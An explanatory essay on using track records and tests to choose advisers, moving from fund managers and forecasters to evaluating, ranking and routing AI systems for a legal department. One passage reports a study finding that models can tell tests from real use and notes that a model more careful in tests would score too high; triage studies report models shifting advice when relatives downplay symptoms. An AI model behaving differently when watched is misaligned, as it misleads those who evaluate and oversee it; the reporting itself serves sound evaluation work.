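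The connections did not help the sponsors choose well. Over the three years after hiring, the managers they chose returned a total of 0.93 percentage points less than the managers they passed over. Public pension funds account for the whole shortfall. Other sponsors' choices did about as well as the alternatives. Sponsors also did not get lower fees or steadier returns from managers they had connections with. Goyal and colleagues say trustees may have benefited in ways the data do not measure, such as a quicker search or less risk of bad publicity.

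A company choosing an AI system may be drawn to a familiar vendor for similar reasons. But it can avoid one of the pension board's problems, because it can put the same questions to the systems it rejected and find out whether it chose well.

### How skill can exist without showing in returns

Some fund managers can be more skilled than others even if past returns do not predict future returns. Berk and Green (2004) show this in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, using a model in which some managers are better than others, investors learn who they are, and future returns are still unpredictable.

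Suppose a manager can pick shares that beat the index by 3 percentage points a year before costs, and charges a 1% fee. The return falls as the fund grows, because large orders move prices against the buyer and the manager runs out of good ideas. Say it falls by one percentage point for every $100 million in the fund. With $50 million, investors earn 1.5 percentage points more than the index (3 − 1 − 0.5).

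Other investors notice and put money in. The fund grows, and each extra dollar makes trading more expensive. At $200 million, the advantage is gone (3 − 1 − 2 = 0), so investors stop adding money. The manager is as skilled as before, but investors now earn no more than they would from the index.

A weaker manager, who can beat the index by only 2%, reaches the same point at $100 million. Investors can expect the same return from both funds, so they can't tell which manager is better by comparing returns. The better manager has a larger fund and collects $2 million a year in fees, compared with $1 million for the weaker manager.

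Nobody knows a manager's skill at the start, including the manager. Investors begin with an estimate and revise it each year by a fraction w of the amount by which the fund beat or trailed the index:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (fund's return − index return), where w = ω/(γ + tω)

Here t is the number of years of returns so far, ω measures how informative one year's return is, and γ measures how confident investors were in their first estimate. If ω and γ are equal, w is 1/2 after one year and 1/11 after ten, so young funds gain or lose money much faster than old ones.

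If the manager of the $200 million fund beats the index by 2% in the first year, investors raise their estimate of the manager's skill from 3% to 4%. The fund then grows to $300 million, and its expected advantage is zero again. Investors are right to treat the good year as evidence of skill, but those who join afterwards gain no advantage because everyone else has seen the same evidence.

Berk and Green (2002), in the working-paper version of *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, fitted their model to data on how money moves between funds and how long funds survive. The data were consistent with about 80% of managers having enough skill to earn back their fees, but that estimate depends on the model. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model mishandles changes in fund size caused by investment returns,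 and proposes an alternative. The model also implies that past winners and losers should do equally well afterwards, so it cannot explain reversals as large as the one among large-cap funds after 2022.

Regardless of those details, a record stops predicting what a client will gain if other people can act on the same record and doing so uses up the advantage.

### Skill in single decisions

A fund's return combines hundreds of decisions, some much better than others. In *Best Ideas*, Antón, Cohen and Polk (2021) looked for the shares that managers of US funds believed in most between 1983 and 2018. They inferred conviction from how much larger a share's weight was in the fund than in the market, multiplied by the volatility specific to that share. They reasoned that a manager who takes a large position in a risky share must expect a high return from it.

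For example, suppose a share makes up 1% of the market and 5% of a manager's fund, and its own volatility is 30% a year. Its score is 0.04 × 0.30, or 0.012. A share with the same excess weight but a volatility of 20% scores 0.008. The share with the highest score is the manager's best idea.

The best ideas of the most active quarter of funds beat both the market and those funds' other stocks by about 2.8% to 4.5% a year, depending on the benchmark. Most of the other stocks showed no significant advantage. The typical fund held about 160 stocks, so a few good picks were mixed with many ordinary ones.

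Managers have reasons to hold shares other than their best ideas. A fund with only five holdings would be volatile and expensive to trade, and it could not absorb as much money, which would limit the manager's fees. So a manager with a mediocre overall record may still be skilled at picking a few shares. Antón and colleagues conclude that investors would gain if managers concentrated on their best ideas. The equivalent for AI would be to act only on the answers in which the system is most confident. But managers risk their clients' money and their own reputations on their best ideas, while an AI system risks nothing by reporting high confidence.

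Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues (2021), in *Selling Fast and Buying Slow*, found a bigger contrast within the work of the same managers. They had daily records of 783 professionally managed portfolios, worth $573 million on average, with 4.4 million trades between 2000 and 2016. They judged each sale by comparing the share sold with another chosen at random from the same portfolio. A manager with no skill would match this benchmark on average.

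The shares that managers bought beat random purchases by more than one percentage point a year, but their choices of what to sell lowered returns by about 0.8 points a year compared with random sales. This is odd, because buying and selling both require a forecast of how a share will do.

The explanation seems to be that managers paid too little attention to selling. In interviews, they described it mainly as a way to raise cash for the next purchase. They were more than 50% more likely to sell their best and worst recent performers than shares with middling returns, but showed no such pattern when buying. When a company's earnings announcement gave them a reason to think about its shares, their sales that day beat the random benchmark, which suggests they could sell well when they paid attention.

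Someone who chose a manager for a record of good purchases would therefore have learnt little about how well that manager sold. The manager's overall return would not have shown this either, because it combines the results of purchases and sales. Other kinds of adviser may be just as uneven, and their average error rate matters less than their error rate on the type of question being asked.

Suppose the legal department's AI system errs on 1% of 800 routine questions, such as notice periods, and on 21% of 200 questions about whether to end a contract. Its overall error rate is 5%, the figure used so far. A department that has recorded only the average will pay for the $150 check on every answer, at a total cost of $1.16 million a year. If it has recorded both rates, it can follow the routine answers unchecked, with expected losses of $400,000, and send the other 200 questions to counsel for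 another $400,000. With the same AI system, the more detailed record saves $360,000 and reduces the number of wrong answers acted on from 15 to 8.

### Forecasters who stay good

Track records work much better in forecasting. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran tournaments in which teams predicted political and economic events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and scored their forecasts.

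In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues analysed two years of forecasts by 743 of these volunteers on 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. They used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)², or 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Giving every outcome equal odds would have scored 0.53 on average, and the volunteers averaged 0.30.

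Volunteers could choose their questions, so a good score might have come from choosing easy ones. To account for this, Mellers and colleagues compared each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. After the first 25 questions had closed, they identified the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters, who had attempted only about 15 questions each on average. For the rest of the two years, the two groups' scores differed by an average of more than half a standard deviation.

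Most of the very best forecasters also kept their position. Each year, the project put the top 2% into elite teams and called them superforecasters. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, citing a book by the project's co-leader Philip Tetlock, reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If rankings were pure luck, about 2% would have. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's performance and the next was 0.65, so someone well above average one year was likely to be above average the next, but by about a third less.

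*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* notes that the superforecasters stayed accurate two years in a row, when some would be expected to slip back. But the project had also given them excellent teammates, so this result doesn't isolate individual skill. Mellers and colleagues left the elite teams out of their main analysis, which makes their result more convincing, but some of the gap between their best and worst groups may still come from ordinary teamwork and training, both of which improved accuracy.

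This may not matter to a client, who gets the benefit of a forecaster's good team as long as the team stays together. Similarly, the legal department relies on an AI model together with its instructions and its access to legal databases. If the vendor removes the databases, the track record no longer describes the system the department is using.

### When a record predicts

Fund managers and forecasters both deal with an uncertain future, so the difficulty of prediction alone cannot explain why track records are so much more useful for choosing forecasters than for choosing fund managers.

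One difference is that the forecasters were scored on many separate outcomes, an average of 121 questions each. A fund manager makes many more decisions than that, but the client usually sees only the total return, in which luck plays a large part. Suppose that a manager beats the index by 2% a year on average, and that luck typically moves each year's result by six percentage points in either direction. Over n years, luck typically moves the average by about 6/√n points. A common minimum for telling skill from luck is an advantage twice that size, which this manager would take 36 years to reach. Outcomes that depend on the same event also provide less evidence than independent ones, as the large-cap funds showed in 2023.

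Forecasters also got useful feedback quickly. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and the project updated everyone's scores whenever one closed. Quick feedback is not enough, because fund investors can see prices every day and still learn little about skill. But slow feedback can make a record useless. AI Impacts quotes Tetlock as saying that in his earlier research, the accuracy of expert predictions fell towards chance about five years out. A good record on questions that close within months may therefore be weak evidence that an adviser can give good advice on a ten-year contract.

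The adviser must also stay the same long enough for its track record to remain relevant. A quarter of the US share funds in the top half for 2016–2020 changed their investment style in the next five years, so even a meaningful record would have described how those funds used to invest.

Finally, an undervalued share stops being undervalued once enough people have bought it, but a forecast does not become less accurate when other people copy it. This is why Berk and Green's argument applies to fund managers and not to forecasters. It would apply to managers even if clients could measure their skill perfectly.

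### Where AI advisers differ from fund managers

Most advice from an AI system is like a forecast in this last respect. If the system correctly tells the legal department that a dismissal requires three months' notice, the answer is just as useful when a thousand other companies receive it. A reliable system can become popular without becoming less reliable, so its record can keep predicting its accuracy.

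Some advice, however, loses value when other people receive it too. If a chatbot recommends the same share to millions of people, the share's price will rise until the recommendation is worthless. Advice on bidding in an auction or negotiating a settlement may also lose value if the other side consults the same system. A record of past gains from such advice warrants almost as much scepticism as a fund's record.

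Even when accuracy lasts, the buyer may not keep the benefit. In Berk and Green's model, a fund's size adjusts until investors gain nothing. An AI vendor can raise its price instead. A department that checks its answers gains $486 per question from the 2% system, and a vendor without serious competitors could charge nearly all of that. The department would then make fewer mistakes but save almost no money. Competition between similar systems would let the buyer keep more of the gain.

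A buyer can also test AI systems before relying on them. If one system errs on 5% of questions and another on 2%, a test of 1,000 representative questions would nearly always show which is better. But when many similar systems are tested, the top scorer will tend to be somewhat worse than its score, a problem known as the winner's curse.

The main disadvantage is that vendors often replace an AI model within months. If the model changes every six months, the department will put only about ten of its 20 yearly questions about acquisitions to each version, and it may discover any mistakes long after that version has been replaced. For such questions, a record of real outcomes will nearly always describe a system that the department no longer uses.

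The remedy is to repeat the test for each new version, which costs little once the department has a set of questions with reliable answers. Buying 300 answers from counsel would cost $600,000. But a department that checks the 5% adviser already sends about 130 flagged answers a year to counsel, and it can reuse counsel's replies as long as the law has not changed. About 27% of the flagged answers were wrong, compared with 5% of all answers, so testing on these questions alone would make the system look far less reliable than it is. The department should add some ordinary questions before using the set to estimate an error rate.

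## Testing and ranking AI systems as advisers

How much the legal department learns from testing AI systems depends on which questions it chooses, how many it can ask, and how it grades the answers.

### Designing the test

The questions should come from the department's own work, in the words its staff used. Public benchmarks contain other people's questions, and models may have been trained on the answers. A random sample of last year's questions is the simplest choice, but it will include few of the rare questions on which an error would do the most harm. The department can add more of these if it corrects for them when calculating an overall error rate. For example, the system described earlier is wrong on 1% of 800 routine questions and 21% of 200 questions about ending a contract. A test with equal numbers of each would suggest an error rate of 11%. Weighting the two rates by how often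 each kind of question arises gives the correct rate of 5%.

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran a careful test of this kind on medical advice in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. They collected 150 questions that patients might ask about breathing problems, 50 each at low, moderate and high risk. Before anyone saw an answer, a panel of clinicians specified what a good answer to each question must contain, how urgently the patient should seek care, and which mistakes could cause harm. In July 2026, the researchers asked three models every question, each in a new conversation. Two respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which model had produced them.

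The physicians graded accuracy and safety separately, because an answer can explain an illness correctly and still tell the patient to wait too long. A disclaimer did not make up for bad advice. A legal department could also grade safety separately by recording what the company would lose if it acted on each wrong answer.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable answers | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
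| Answers with a major safety error | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| High-risk questions: advice not urgent enough | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Questions with the same practical advice both times | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

The last row comes from asking every question again about ten days later. Repetition matters because a user normally gets only one answer, and the next person to ask may get a different one. A consistent model can still give bad advice, however. Asking 150 questions twice also gives less information than asking 300 different questions, because a model that gets a hard question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again.

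The high-risk figures are the most important in the table but the least precise. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough on 4 of 50 questions, so the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 2% to 19%.

### How many questions it takes to compare two systems

Suppose system A answers 95% of 500 questions correctly and system B answers 93% of the same questions correctly. On 20 questions only A is right, and on 10 only B is right. The systems therefore differ in correctness on 30 questions, or 6%, and the two-point gap comes entirely from those 30. If d is the gap, u the share of questions on which the systems differ, and n the number of questions, the 95% interval for the true gap is

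d ± 1.96 × √((u − d²)/n)

which is 2 ± 2.1 points. The interval just includes zero, so the department can't rule out that the systems are equally good. Using the same questions for both systems helps a lot. If each had answered a different set of 500, the interval would be ±2.9 points.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, the department needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (u − d²)/d²

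questions, or some 1,170. With different questions for each system, it would need about 2,210 for each.

If a department follows the advice unchecked, two percentage points of accuracy are worth $1,000 per question (2% of $50,000), or $1 million a year. But if the two systems have error rates of 5% and 7%, the department would do better to use the $150 check with either one. The better system is then worth only $324 more per question, or $324,000 a year.

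If two systems cost the same, the department should take the one with the higher score, even if the difference is not statistically significant. When A really is two points better than B, it will score higher in about 96% of 500-question tests, although the gap will be significant in slightly less than half of them. Significance matters more if A costs more than B, or if the department would have to retrain its staff to switch.

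The department can reduce the cost of a large test by paying counsel to answer only the questions on which the two systems disagree, because questions on which they give the same answer don't affect the gap in their accuracy. In this example, the systems disagree on the 6% of questions where one is right and the other wrong, plus at most 3% where both are wrong in different ways. Counsel would answer about 70 to 105 questions instead of all 1,170, at a cost of $140,000 to $210,000 instead of $2.34 million. The department would learn which system is better, but not how often either one errs, because both may give the same wrong answer.

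### Why the top scorer is usually worse than its score

Suppose the department tests 20 systems on 200 questions each, and all of them have a true accuracy of 95%. Luck moves each score by about 1.5 points in either direction. If the systems' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will average nearly 98%, an effect known as the winner's curse. If the department believed that score, it would expect unchecked errors to cost a little over $1,000 per question, but they would actually cost $2,500.

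The usual correction is to move each score towards the average of all the candidates. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, give the formula in a study of experiments in which a company tries several options and adopts the best:

corrected score = α × score + (1 − α) × average score, where α = τ²/(τ² + e²)

Here e is the standard error of a score, which is 1.54 points for a 95% score on 200 questions, and τ² is the variance of the systems' true accuracies. The department can estimate τ² by subtracting e² from the variance of the observed scores.

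If the scores have a standard deviation of 2.15 points, τ² is about 2.25 and α is 0.49. A top score of 98% among systems that average 95% is then corrected to about 96.5%, so the department should expect the winner to err on 3.5% of questions rather than 2%. If the scores vary no more than chance would produce, as with 20 equally good systems, α is zero and every corrected score is 95%.

When all the systems answer the same number of questions, the correction changes how accurate the department should expect the winner to be, but not how the systems rank. Berman and colleagues treat estimating the winner's performance and choosing a winner as separate problems. Suppose the winner scored 98% but is truly 95% accurate, while the best candidate is truly 96% accurate. The winner's score is three points too high, but the department loses only one point of accuracy by choosing it. In their simulations,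 choosing the option with the highest score was the best way to keep that loss small, but no single correction was best for estimating the winner's true performance. When two options were nearly equal, the best method was to choose on one half of the data, measure the choice on the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. When one option was far ahead, the uncorrected score was the most accurate.

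The estimate of τ² is unreliable when there are only a few candidates. The formula will also underrate a system that really is far better than the rest.

### How much leaderboards overstate the leader

Many buyers rely on public leaderboards, which may compare dozens or hundreds of systems. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the winner's curse inflates the top score on 14 such leaderboards. They drew a random subset of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the systems on it, and recorded how far the winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full set. They repeated this 5,000 times and scaled the average down, because luck has less effect on a larger set of tasks.

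| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Top score | Corrected | Systems in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| LiveBench (following instructions) | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| WildBench (everyday requests) | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

The overstatement ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point on seven of the 14 leaderboards. It was largest on two benchmarks with only 50 tasks. On 12 of the leaderboards, the top tier contained more than one system. Systems in that tier have overlapping plausible ranks, so the data do not clearly separate them.

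On SWE-bench Verified, two systems tied for first place. They came first in 31% and 29% of the random subsets, but the third-placed system came first in 26%. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points, the amount by which Xu and colleagues estimate the leaders' score was inflated. The data date from August 2024 to April 2026, and newer models have since overtaken these leaders, but the same problem will arise wherever close competitors are tested on a limited number of tasks.

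The researchers tested their method by choosing winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and measuring them on the other half. The winners' scores were too high by 2.4 points on average before the correction and off by 0.7 points after it.

In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the shrinkage formula did much worse. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high before shrinkage and still 1.10 points too high afterward. The researchers' own correction left it only 0.21 points too high. Shrinkage probably did little because the leaderboard includes many weak systems, which widen the overall spread of scores, so the formula barely adjusts the close scores at the top. A department that uses shrinkage should therefore include only its serious candidates in the average.

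Larger benchmarks reduce the overstatement, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 630 tasks to reduce the overstatement to one point, and about 2,500 to reduce it to half a point.

### Whether a ranking holds for new questions

These corrections assume that future questions will resemble the test questions. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* that buyers should judge a leaderboard by whether its ranking predicts the ranking on new tasks. They cite a competition in which 149 teams built AI agents for industrial maintenance. Teams could see their scores on a public set of tasks, and the organisers then evaluated the agents on a hidden set.

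In the planning contest, the correlation between the public and hidden rankings was 0.69 across 20 teams, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Scores still fell by an average of 11.3 points on the hidden tasks. In the execution contest, the correlation was −0.13, based on only 13 teams, with a plausible range of −0.64 to 0.45. Patel and colleagues call the execution result only suggestive. This evidence suggests that a public ranking can be informative about the order of systems while overestimating their performance.

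They also propose tests that a legal department could easily copy. The department could rank the systems on employment questions and see whether the ranking holds for tax questions. It could also reword questions, change the names and dates, or add irrelevant background, none of which should affect a good adviser's answer.

More questions of the same kind do not always make a ranking more reliable. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined results from 22 benchmarks for AI agents. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. Some models do better with one scaffold and some with another. The researchers measure the reliability of a ranking of models on a scale from 0 to 1:

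reliability = M/(M + T/n + S/a + E/(na))

M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. T is the variance from models doing well on different tasks, S is the variance from models suiting different scaffolds, and E is the remaining noise. The number of tasks in the test is n, and the number of scaffolds is a. As n grows, T/n and E/(na) shrink towards zero, but S/a does not change. If S equals M and the test uses two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 0.67, however many tasks the test includes.

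Hardy and colleagues calculate that, on the benchmarks they studied, adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. If the aim is to rank models across varied work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. A department that wants one adviser for everything should likewise divide its test questions among its fields of law, even if that leaves fewer questions in each.

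Rankings of complete systems were much more reliable (0.94 to 0.99) than rankings of the models inside them (0.15 to 0.84). This helps buyers, because they use complete systems. The department should test each product with the instructions and legal databases it will use in practice, and give less weight to leaderboard results for the same model running with other software.

Another difficulty is that models can often recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. The study did not measure whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, so the size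 of any resulting error in their scores is unknown. But a model that is more careful in tests than in ordinary use would score too high. Real questions in their original wording are harder to recognise as tests, and the department can also examine answers that the system has already given in ordinary work.

### Estimating an error rate from audits

An audit is a thorough check of an answer against the truth. Here, that means having counsel answer the question independently. To estimate the error rate, the department must randomly select the answers it audits rather than picking ones that look doubtful.

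If the true error rate is p, the chance that k audits find no errors is (1 − p)ᵏ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/k), or about 3/k

After 100 clean audits, for example, the department can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%.

The legal department's break-even error rate, below which checking costs more than it saves, is about 1.0355%. Showing that a system's error rate is below this takes 288 audits with no errors, which would cost $576,000. Even a good system that errs on 0.5% of questions has just a 24% chance of passing.

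If the audits find some errors, the same reasoning gives a more general bound. Let x be the number of wrong answers in k audits. The upper bound U is the error rate at which x or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ (from i = 0 to x) C(k, i) × Uⁱ × (1 − U)ᵏ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers from k. A spreadsheet can solve this with BETA.INV(0.95, x + 1, k − x). With one error, the department needs 457 audits to show that the rate is below break-even, and with two errors it needs 606. It should decide on the number of audits beforehand, because if it restarts the count after every error, even a bad system will eventually produce 288 clean audits in a row.

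If x of k audits find an error, the two-sided 95% interval for the error rate runs from BETA.INV(0.025, x, k − x + 1) to BETA.INV(0.975, x + 1, k − x), and the lower limit is zero if x is zero. If 15 of 300 audits find an error, the interval is 2.8% to 8.1%. That interval is wide, but it is enough to choose a policy, because the $150 check is the cheapest option at every error rate between 1.04% and 10.2%.

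Showing that an adviser needs checking also takes far fewer audits than showing that it doesn't. A system that errs on 5% of questions will produce about three errors in 60 audits, while a system at the break-even rate would produce that many only about 2.5% of the time. So 60 audits, costing $120,000, will often be enough to justify checking, but showing that checks can be dropped takes nearly five times as many, even if every answer is right.

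### Errors that an average hides

An overall error rate gives every error the same weight. Suppose two systems each give 1,000 pieces of advice a year. The first makes 50 errors, each costing $10,000. The second makes 20, of which 19 cost $10,000 each and one, on an acquisition, costs $4 million. The second system is 98% accurate and the first 95%, but the second's errors cost $4.19 million, compared with $500,000 for the first. The department should therefore estimate a separate error rate for each level of severity and multiply each rate by the average cost of an error at that level.

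A test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, shows how much an average can hide. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 patient descriptions and presented each in 16 versions. They asked the tool whether the patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department.

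Half of the descriptions had a single correct answer, and on these the tool was right 66% of the time. It did best on cases of intermediate urgency, with 93% accuracy for patients who needed an appointment within weeks and 77% for those who needed one within 24 to 48 hours. It was right for only 35% of patients who could stay at home and 48% of emergencies. A patient who sees a doctor unnecessarily loses some time, but 33 of the 64 emergency responses told a patient in danger to seek care within a day or two.

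Those 64 responses cover only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma attack accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further 128 responses about four textbook emergencies, including stroke, the tool never understated the urgency. The 52% failure rate is therefore better treated as evidence of a weakness with conditions that are dangerous because of how they are progressing than as an estimate for emergencies in general.

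The form of the test may also have affected the result. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes a partial replication on other models, because ChatGPT Health was not available in the researchers' region. Those models recommended too little urgency at different rates depending on whether they had to choose one of four letters or could reply in their own words. If the department's staff will ask open questions, the test should ask them too.

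Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that other people's opinions affected the tool's recommendations. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 13% of responses when family or friends had played down the symptoms, and in 3% when they had not. Managers often tell lawyers which answer they want, so the department should leave such remarks in its test questions.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) uses missed emergencies as its main measure and overall accuracy as a secondary one. The chatbots missed 23 emergencies and reported high confidence each time. They reported high confidence in 96% of all their answers, so their confidence ratings were of little use for finding the errors.

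Averages also hide how much a system's answers to the same question vary. HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, measures this with a worst-of-k score, which is the lowest score among k answers to each question, averaged across questions. A system with a 5% chance of error on every answer would get all 16 attempts at a question right only 44% of the time (0.95¹⁶), so its worst-of-16 score would be 44%. A second system that always failed on the same 5% of questions would still score 95%. Both have the same average, but the department could find many of the first system's errors by asking again, and none of the second's. In the more recent test of breathing questions, asking a second time changed the practical advice on 6% to 15% of questions, depending on the model.

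A test large enough to show that the most serious errors are sufficiently rare may be unaffordable. To keep the yearly chance of ruin to 1%, the department needs an error rate of no more than about 0.1% on the 50 questions a year that could bankrupt the company. Showing that a system meets this standard takes nearly 3,000 audits that find no errors, or 60 years' worth of such questions. The audits would cost about $6 million, whereas sending all 50 questions to counsel costs $100,000 a year.

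## Choosing a different model for each question

Testing whole systems leads the department to use one adviser for every question, but it may do better with two. Its system gets 1% of the 800 routine questions wrong and 21% of the 200 questions about ending a contract. Suppose a second system gets 4% of the routine questions wrong and 8% of the others. Their overall error rates are nearly equal, at 5% and 4.8%. If the department sends each kind of question to the system that handles it better, it gets 24 wrong answers a year instead of about 50.

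In routing, a program called a router reads each question and picks a model before any answer exists.

*Routeability Before Routing* (Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues, 2026) traces routing to the algorithm selection problem, which the computer scientist John Rice formulated in 1976. Several programs can solve the same type of problem, but none is best on every instance. Rice proposed measuring features of each instance and using them to choose the program. Routing is harder because the features have to capture the meaning of a text and the set of available models keeps changing.

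### How a simple router works

The router first uses a small language model called an encoder to turn the question into a vector, which is a list of typically several hundred numbers representing the question's meaning. The encoder gives similar vectors to questions with similar meanings.

The router then predicts how well each model would answer. The simplest method multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results:

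predicted score of model m = bₘ + wₘ₁x₁ + wₘ₂x₂ + … 

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the numbers in the vector. Each model has its own weights, fitted to its graded answers to a shared set of past questions. Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues use ridge regression, which chooses weights that predict the past scores well but penalises large ones, to keep the router from fitting chance patterns in the data.

Finally, the router picks the model with the highest predicted score. If the predictions for a question about redundancy pay are 0.93, 0.89 and 0.95, the third model answers it.

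A nearest-neighbour router, which needs no weights, finds the past questions (say, 20) whose vectors are closest to the new question's and picks the model that answered the most of them correctly.

### Routing by expected loss

The highest predicted score is the right target only if all errors cost the same. Otherwise the router should pick the model with the lowest expected loss:

expected loss = model's fee + (chance of each kind of error × cost of that error), summed over all kinds of error

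Suppose a question about a supply contract can go wrong in a minor way that costs $10,000 or a serious way that costs $200,000. Model A makes minor errors on 3% of such questions and serious ones on 1%, so its expected loss is $300 + $2,000 = $2,300. Model B makes minor errors on 5.8% and serious ones on 0.2%, so its expected loss is $580 + $400 = $980. B is the better choice, even though it is wrong on 6% of questions and A on only 4%. Following A unchecked would also cost more on average than the $2,000 that outside counsel charges.

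The chances are hard to estimate. Telling a 1% rate of serious errors from a 0.2% rate takes hundreds of graded answers to that kind of question, and the department is unlikely to have that many. It may have to set some rules by hand, such as never sending acquisition questions to a model it has not tested on them.

Most routers weigh accuracy against fees instead. *LLMRank* (Agrawal and Gupta, 2025) defines a model's utility as its quality minus λ times its cost, where the user sets λ, and its router picks the model with the highest predicted utility. If a wrong answer costs $50,000 and nobody checks it, a model that costs 10 cents more per question pays for itself if it prevents one error in 500,000 questions. The department should therefore ignore fees almost entirely, but a company sorting millions of customer emails should take them into account.

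### Headroom

The usual standard for a router is the single best model, the one with the highest average score, used for every question. The upper limit is the oracle, an imaginary router that knows in advance which models will be right. Headroom is the gap between the two. In this example, three models answer five questions:

| Question | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period for a dismissal | Right | Right | Right |
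| Cancelling after a late delivery | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Renewing a lease | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Sales tax on an export | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Ownership of an employee's invention | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Total | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

A is the single best model, with 60%. The oracle scores 100%, because at least one model answers each question correctly, so the headroom is 40 percentage points. The share of headroom that a router captures is

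(router's score − single best model's score) / (oracle's score − single best model's score)

A router that sends the tax question to B and everything else to A scores 80% and captures half of the headroom. If it also sends the lease question to C, its score falls back to 60% and it captures none of the headroom. One more such mistake would make the share negative.

Headroom overstates what routing can achieve, because part of the oracle's gain comes from chance. Suppose two models each err at random on 5% of questions, independently of each other. At least one of them is right 99.75% of the time, so the oracle scores 4.75 points higher than either model alone. No router can capture any of that headroom, since nothing in a question shows which model will err. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, therefore distinguish the oracle's gain from the most that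 any router could gain with the information it has, which is usually unknown. A router's failure does not prove that the questions contain no useful information, because a better router might find it.

Asking each question many times can separate luck from skill. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) had three models solve each of 500 competition maths problems 30 times. The two stronger models were each right 96.1% of the time. Always using the model with the better success rate on each problem would have raised that to 97.4%, a gain of only 1.27 points. Picking a correct answer whenever at least one model gave one, based on a single answer from each, would have scored between 97.4% and 98.6%, depending on which answers were recorded. Asking one of the strong models three times produced at least one correct answer about as often as asking all three models once each.

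Luck does not explain all the headroom that researchers report. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked each question in one of their benchmarks ten times and counted a model as right if most of its answers were right. About 93% of the gap between the best router and the oracle remained. Chen's result probably has more to do with the strength of the models, which made few errors that a router could prevent.

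### How much of the headroom routers capture

The broadest comparison is *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026), which covers 33 models, 21 datasets and about 400,000 graded answers. It confirms that models have different strengths. Among 20 small models, some led on mathematics, others on programming, and others on logic or recognising emotions.

The leading routers nevertheless performed alike. One of them, Avengers, matched routers built on neural networks just by grouping similar questions and using the model that did best on each group. All came close to what a user would get by picking the best model for each dataset. This suggests that they mostly learned to tell mathematics from programming, and learned little about individual questions.

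The routers did badly on the questions where the choice of model mattered most. On 410 questions, about 12% of the test set, at most three of the 20 small models were right. Avengers picked a correct model for 24.6% of these questions, and EmbedLLM, another leading router, did so for 23.2%. Both did better than picking at random, which would have succeeded at most 15% of the time.

In a second test with 13 larger models, several routers did worse than GPT-5, the best model in that pool. OpenRouter, a commercial router, had an average accuracy 24.7% lower than GPT-5's. It chose from its own set of models, which users could not change, so that set may explain part of the gap. The models in this test are also more than a year old.

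Lu, Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods were within 0.22 points of each other on average, while the best results were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. Nearest-neighbour routing was among the top two on every benchmark.

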